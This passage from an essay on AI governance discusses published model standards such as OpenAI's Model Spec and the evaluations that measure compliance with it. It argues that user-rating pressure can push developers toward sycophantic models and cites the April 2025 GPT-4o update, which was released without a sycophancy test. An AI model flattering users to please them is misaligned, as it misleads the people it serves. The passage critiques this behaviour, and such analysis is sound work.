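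Publishing the standards helps, because outsiders can then compare a model's behaviour with what its developer said it wanted. They can't do this with the unwritten preferences of thousands of raters. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI built to measure how well models follow its Model Spec. But a model can follow a published standard perfectly and still serve users badly if the standard is wrong.

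A developer also depends on its users, who can leave, much as politicians who reappoint judges depend on voters. The developer could limit the pressure to please users by deciding, before it sees their ratings, not to release any version that fails a test for sycophancy. OpenAI had no such test when it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.
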